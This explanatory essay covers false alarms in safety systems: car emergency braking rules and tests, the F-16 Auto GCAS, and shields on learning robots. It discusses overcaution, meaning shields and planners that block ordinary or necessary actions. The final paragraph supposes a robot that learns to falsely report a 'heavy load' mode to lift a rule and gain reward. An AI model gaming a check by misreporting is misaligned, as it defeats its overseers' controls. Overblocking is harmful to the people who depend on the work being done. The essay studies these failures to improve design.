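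Complaints about Teslas rose after the company stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone, as one would expect if the software had lost information it needed. But complaints also rose after Tesla announced a recall for phantom braking, so publicity affects the count too.

### Injuries caused and injuries prevented

A federal standard adopted in May 2024 requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. If the US has about 280 million cars and light trucks, that is about 9 injuries prevented per 100,000 vehicles each year.

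The 93 injury incidents in the CR-V and Accord case amount to about 3 per 100,000 vehicles over several years. If that period was five years, the annual rate is about 0.6 per 100,000. At that rate, the harm would equal the benefit only if owners reported just one injury in fourteen.

The comparison is rough because the benefit is a forecast and the harm comes from unverified reports about models that NHTSA chose to investigate because of complaints. Still, it suggests that emergency braking in cars prevents many more injuries than it causes. That benefit doesn't excuse the false alarms, since Hyundai and Tesla both found ways to reduce them with new software. False braking can also injure the driver behind, who never chose to buy the system.

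Carmakers argue that the new standard will shift the balance. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* quotes John Bozzella, who heads the main US industry group, as saying that cars will drive unpredictably and erratically unless the regulator makes substantial changes. His members would have to pay for compliance, so his forecast isn't impartial. But there is a physical reason to expect more false alarms at higher speeds. A car that decelerates at a constant rate a has to start braking at the latest

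v / 2a

seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary obstacle, where v is its speed. With a at 0.8 g, or 80% of the acceleration of gravity, this is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h. The faster car therefore has to decide earlier and from farther away, when the driver may still be about to steer round the obstacle.

In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator said the technology hadn't progressed as much as expected, according to Land Line.

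### Testing for both errors

The standard sets limits for both kinds of error. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the car must avoid hitting stationary, slower and braking vehicles, as well as test dummies of pedestrians. It must also pass two tests in which braking would be wrong:

- The car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate lying flat on the road, 25 millimetres thick, of the kind that covers roadworks.
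- The car drives at 80 km/h between two parked vehicles that stand 4.5 metres apart.

Testers run both tests with and without the driver braking. In each case, automatic braking must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that the driver's braking alone would produce.

The second test closely matches the problem of deciding early. At 80 km/h, the car has to begin an emergency stop about 31 metres before an obstacle. At that distance, the software must already recognise that the two vehicles are beside its path and not in it. A system that braked for anything nearby might do well in the collision tests but would fail this test.

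The limit still permits some harmful false alarms because it applies to peak deceleration, while the risk of a rear-end collision depends on the total speed lost. A car that wrongly braked at 0.2 g for three seconds would stay within the limit but lose 21 km/h, and a following car that kept its speed would get almost 9 metres closer. The test includes no following vehicle, so it can't show whether the gap would be long enough.

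The two tests also take place in daylight, on a dry road with nothing overhead. Truck drivers have complained about false braking caused by the shadows of overpasses and by guardrails on bends. The standard doesn't cover heavy trucks, but a car with the same weakness could pass both tests. A few runs are also unlikely to reveal a rare error. A car that brakes at one steel plate in a hundred has a 90% chance of passing ten runs in a row.

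A robot shield that refuses every action gets a perfect score if its acceptance test contains only hazards. Designers can copy the pairing of hazardous and safe test cases, but choose more varied safe ones. For the delivery robot, these should include moves that look dangerous in its sensor data, such as passing close to a parked forklift.

### Warnings that pilots switched off

False alarms can also do harm later by teaching people to disregard the safeguard. Before 2014, the US Air Force had fitted the F-16 fighter with six different systems that warned pilots when they were about to fly into the ground. Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. Many warnings came too early and annoyed the pilots, who ignored them or switched the systems off. The warnings also couldn't help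 a pilot who had lost consciousness.

A simplified dive shows why warnings come early. Suppose the aircraft flies at 200 metres a second, pointing 30 degrees below the horizon, so that it loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-out follows roughly a circle with a radius of

v² / 4g = 1,020 metres

because one of the five g only offsets gravity. The aircraft loses another 137 metres before it flies level. If the pilot needs two seconds to react, a warning has to sound at 337 metres at the latest. A pilot who intended to pull out at 250 metres would hear it on every such dive, though never in danger. A system that pulls out by itself can wait until about 137 metres, plus a safety margin, and leave this pilot alone.

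The Air Force's replacement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), first prompts the pilot to act, according to Air Combat Command. If the pilot doesn't, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a 5 g climb and then returns control.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System's designers required it first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

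It may seem odd to rank saving the pilot last, but a warning only protects people who heed it:

share of crashes prevented = share detected × share of warnings heeded

In a made-up example, a sensitive system detects 95% of impending crashes, but pilots heed only half of its warnings, so it prevents 47.5% of the crashes. A less sensitive system detects only 80%, but pilots heed 90% of its warnings, so it prevents 72%. Keeping false alarms rare matters even more if pilots can turn the system off, because it prevents no crashes while it is off.

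Auto GCAS has a good field record. The Air Force introduced it on F-16s in 2014, and AFRL, the laboratory where Burns works, later credited it with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. A more recent count in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations have an interest in the system's reputation, but an aircraft that recovers while its pilot is unconscious is fairly clear evidence of a save. These counts do not measure how often the system took over from a pilot who was in no danger.

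As in the maze, better information also helped engineers reduce both missed hazards and false alarms. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that changes since 2010, including better trajectory predictions and different altitude buffers, widened the protection and reduced the potential for nuisance.

Hospital prescribing software has a similar problem, because doctors often dismiss its warnings about drug interactions. A dismissed warning doesn't prove harm, since the doctor may have checked the combination and judged it safe. The harm comes when doctors are so used to dismissing warnings that they dismiss a correct one.

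Car regulators chose a different remedy from the Air Force's. The braking standard bars manufacturers from fitting a general off switch. This stops annoyed drivers from disabling the protection, but it also means they can't switch off a system that repeatedly brakes for nothing, so the limit on false activations becomes more important.

### Rules that leave no permitted action

A list of rules can be impossible to obey even if each rule is reasonable. Suppose the manager forbids the robot from going straight at the junction because of forklifts. A second expert forbids turning because the floor is wet, and a third forbids stopping because the junction is in front of a fire exit. If those are the robot's only three actions, it cannot obey all three rules.

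A program with an action mask can't handle this state because the mask formula divides by the total probability of the unmasked actions, which is now zero. Depending on how the programmers deal with the error, the software may crash or execute an arbitrary action. A shield that always falls back on braking would block the fire exit.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that no one can compute a shield for a state without a safe action, and recommends lowering the safety requirements if possible. Designers can prepare for this by ranking the rules, as the Air Force did, so that the software drops the lowest-ranked rule first. If the rule about forklifts ranks first, the one about the fire exit second and the one about the wet floor third, the robot turns onto the wet floor, preferably at low speed.

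A ranking written in advance can still be wrong in a particular place. If the wet floor slopes down to a staircase, the lowest-ranked rule guards against the worst accident. If the experts can find the states where their rules conflict, they can reduce this risk by comparing the expected harm of each action there.

A search can find such conflicts when the map is small enough. The algorithm for computing a shield starts with a list of unsafe states. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into a listed state, and repeats this until the list stops growing. If the designers list the junction because it has no permitted action, the search shows that the robot must not enter it. The robot can then only brake at the start. It breaks no rule there but never delivers a parcel, so the experts would learn of the conflict before they deployed the rules.

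#### Caution about unlikely events

Extreme caution can also leave an agent with no permitted actions. If designers assume that sensors always fail, for example, the agent can hardly do anything safely. A limit on total risk avoids this, but designers still have to decide how to enforce it at each step.

Suppose a robot may run a total risk of at most 10% over four steps, and using action B more than once would exceed this limit. A shield based only on future risk allows B at every step, because the robot could still act safely afterwards. The robot may then use B four times and exceed the limit. A shield that also counts past risks prevents this, but it may block B because of an earlier risk that turned out well. Forbidding B everywhere works in this example, but in larger ones the same approach can leave some states with no permitted action, even though a safe policy exists.

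Crowds produce the same effect. Suppose a robot must avoid every place that a pedestrian could reach, and pedestrians walk at up to 1.5 metres a second. Each pedestrian could reach any point in a circle of 7 square metres within one second, and of 28 square metres within two. With one randomly placed pedestrian per 10 square metres, about half the floor is free if the robot looks one second ahead, but only 6% if it looks two seconds ahead. The free patches will rarely form a path, so the robot stands still.

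In 2010, Trautman and Krause described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops in a crowd because its planner judges every path unsafe. Their evidence came from simulated navigation through recorded crowds, not from a robot that had harmed anyone. They argued that better predictions of each person's movements wouldn't solve the problem, because people in a crowd make room for one another. A planner that ignores this cooperation rejects paths that would open up as the robot approached.

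### Delays that add up

A refusal can also do harm by delaying a necessary action. Suppose the robot carries medicine that has to arrive within eight moves. The short route takes four, so the robot can brake for four false alarms and still arrive on time. A fifth makes the delivery late. A reviewer who examined the refusals one by one would find the fifth no more mistaken than the first.

If the rule at the junction blocks the short route, the medicine is late even without any braking, because the detour takes ten moves. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows designers to include a deadline among the safety requirements, for instance that a drone must reach its target within 30 minutes. The search for states without a safe action would then show at the start that the deadline and the rule conflict. If the deadline is only in the reward, the shield enforces the block regardless of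 the deadline.

Waiting for permission can also be dangerous. Suppose the robot stops in the forklifts' lane to ask a person whether it may continue. If forklifts pass at random, once every ten minutes on average, there is a 5% chance that one arrives during a 30-second wait. The robot should therefore ask before it enters the lane. Both examples are invented, because the braking records mostly concern cars that stopped too readily rather than cars that acted too late.

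### Applying the records to learning agents

These records cover safeguards around human drivers and pilots, so they do not directly measure what happens to a learning agent. How far they apply to one depends on the cause of the harm. Whether a person or a learned policy is in control, a car that stops in front of another creates the same danger, conflicting rules leave no permitted action, and a delay makes a delivery late.

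A learning agent may be at even greater risk from its fallback than a driver is from false braking. Drivers seldom experience false braking, but an agent that explores at random may repeatedly trigger the shield by proposing actions marked unsafe. If each emergency stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, a thousand stops have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one.

Testing the fallback in advance therefore matters more than it would for a human driver. To be 95% confident that the risk per stop is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 tests without an accident. At the same confidence, Mootz and colleagues' 2,500 clean braking tests would support an upper limit on the risk of about 1.2 in 1,000, but only for a ball in a maze with nothing behind it. Tests of the delivery robot should include forklifts following at realistic distances.

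The lesson about ignored warnings applies only in part, because a masked agent can't ignore its mask, however often the mask is wrong. But its operators might disable a whole shield because one rule keeps stopping deliveries. The F-16 record makes this plausible, though warehouse staff may act differently from fighter pilots, and a manager who would take the blame for an accident might leave even a very annoying shield on.

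Designers also should not simply copy the Air Force's order of priorities. A trained pilot who dives towards the ground usually has a reason and intends to pull out, so an interruption is likely to be a false alarm, but an untrained agent that heads for an obstacle may just be choosing moves at random. Non-interference should rank high only once the agent has shown that its unusual actions are generally sound.

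People also notice false alarms that a robot can't. A driver who sees an empty road can report that the car braked for nothing, and most of the cases above began with such reports. A robot with one set of sensors has no second view of the scene, and if the shield blocks a move, the robot's log can't show whether the move would have been safe. To get similar reports, an operator has to record the scene with a separate camera and have someone review the refusals.

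#### Emergencies that the agent has never practised

The braking standard requires the car to alert the driver when it detects a malfunction, such as a blocked sensor. The alert helps because the driver learned to brake without the system. An agent trained behind a shield may never have learned to act safely without it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained snakes in a game behind a strict shield, and without the shield these snakes lost many more games than snakes that had never had one. Applying this result to a failed shield on a real machine is an inference.

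A shield can prevent a learner from practising a manoeuvre that it later needs in an emergency. Suppose an expert forbids a learning car to cross the centre line, and the shield enforces this throughout training. A child then runs into the road, and the car can avoid a collision only by swerving across the empty opposite lane. The shield, if on, blocks the swerve. Even if an operator lifts the rule at that moment, the car may swerve badly because it has never practised such a turn. Engineers would have to train the manoeuvre in a simulator or on a closed track, with the rule switched off, before they could rely on an exception.

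#### Exceptions that someone authorises

The braking standard is an example of writing exceptions in advance. Manufacturers may provide a secure off switch in vehicles owned by law enforcement agencies, presumably because police sometimes have to drive very close to another car. The system may also switch off when the driver selects a towing mode or the low gear range for off-road driving. In most cases it has to return to its normal setting the next time someone starts the car, so a forgotten exception doesn't become permanent.

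With a learning agent, it matters who can activate the exception. A driver who selects the towing mode normally has a trailer. If a robot could lift the rule at the junction by selecting a "heavy load" mode, it would earn 22.7 more per delivery, and training would teach it to report a heavy load every time. The switch therefore has to depend on something the agent can't influence, such as a scale under the loading platform or a key the shift supervisor holds.
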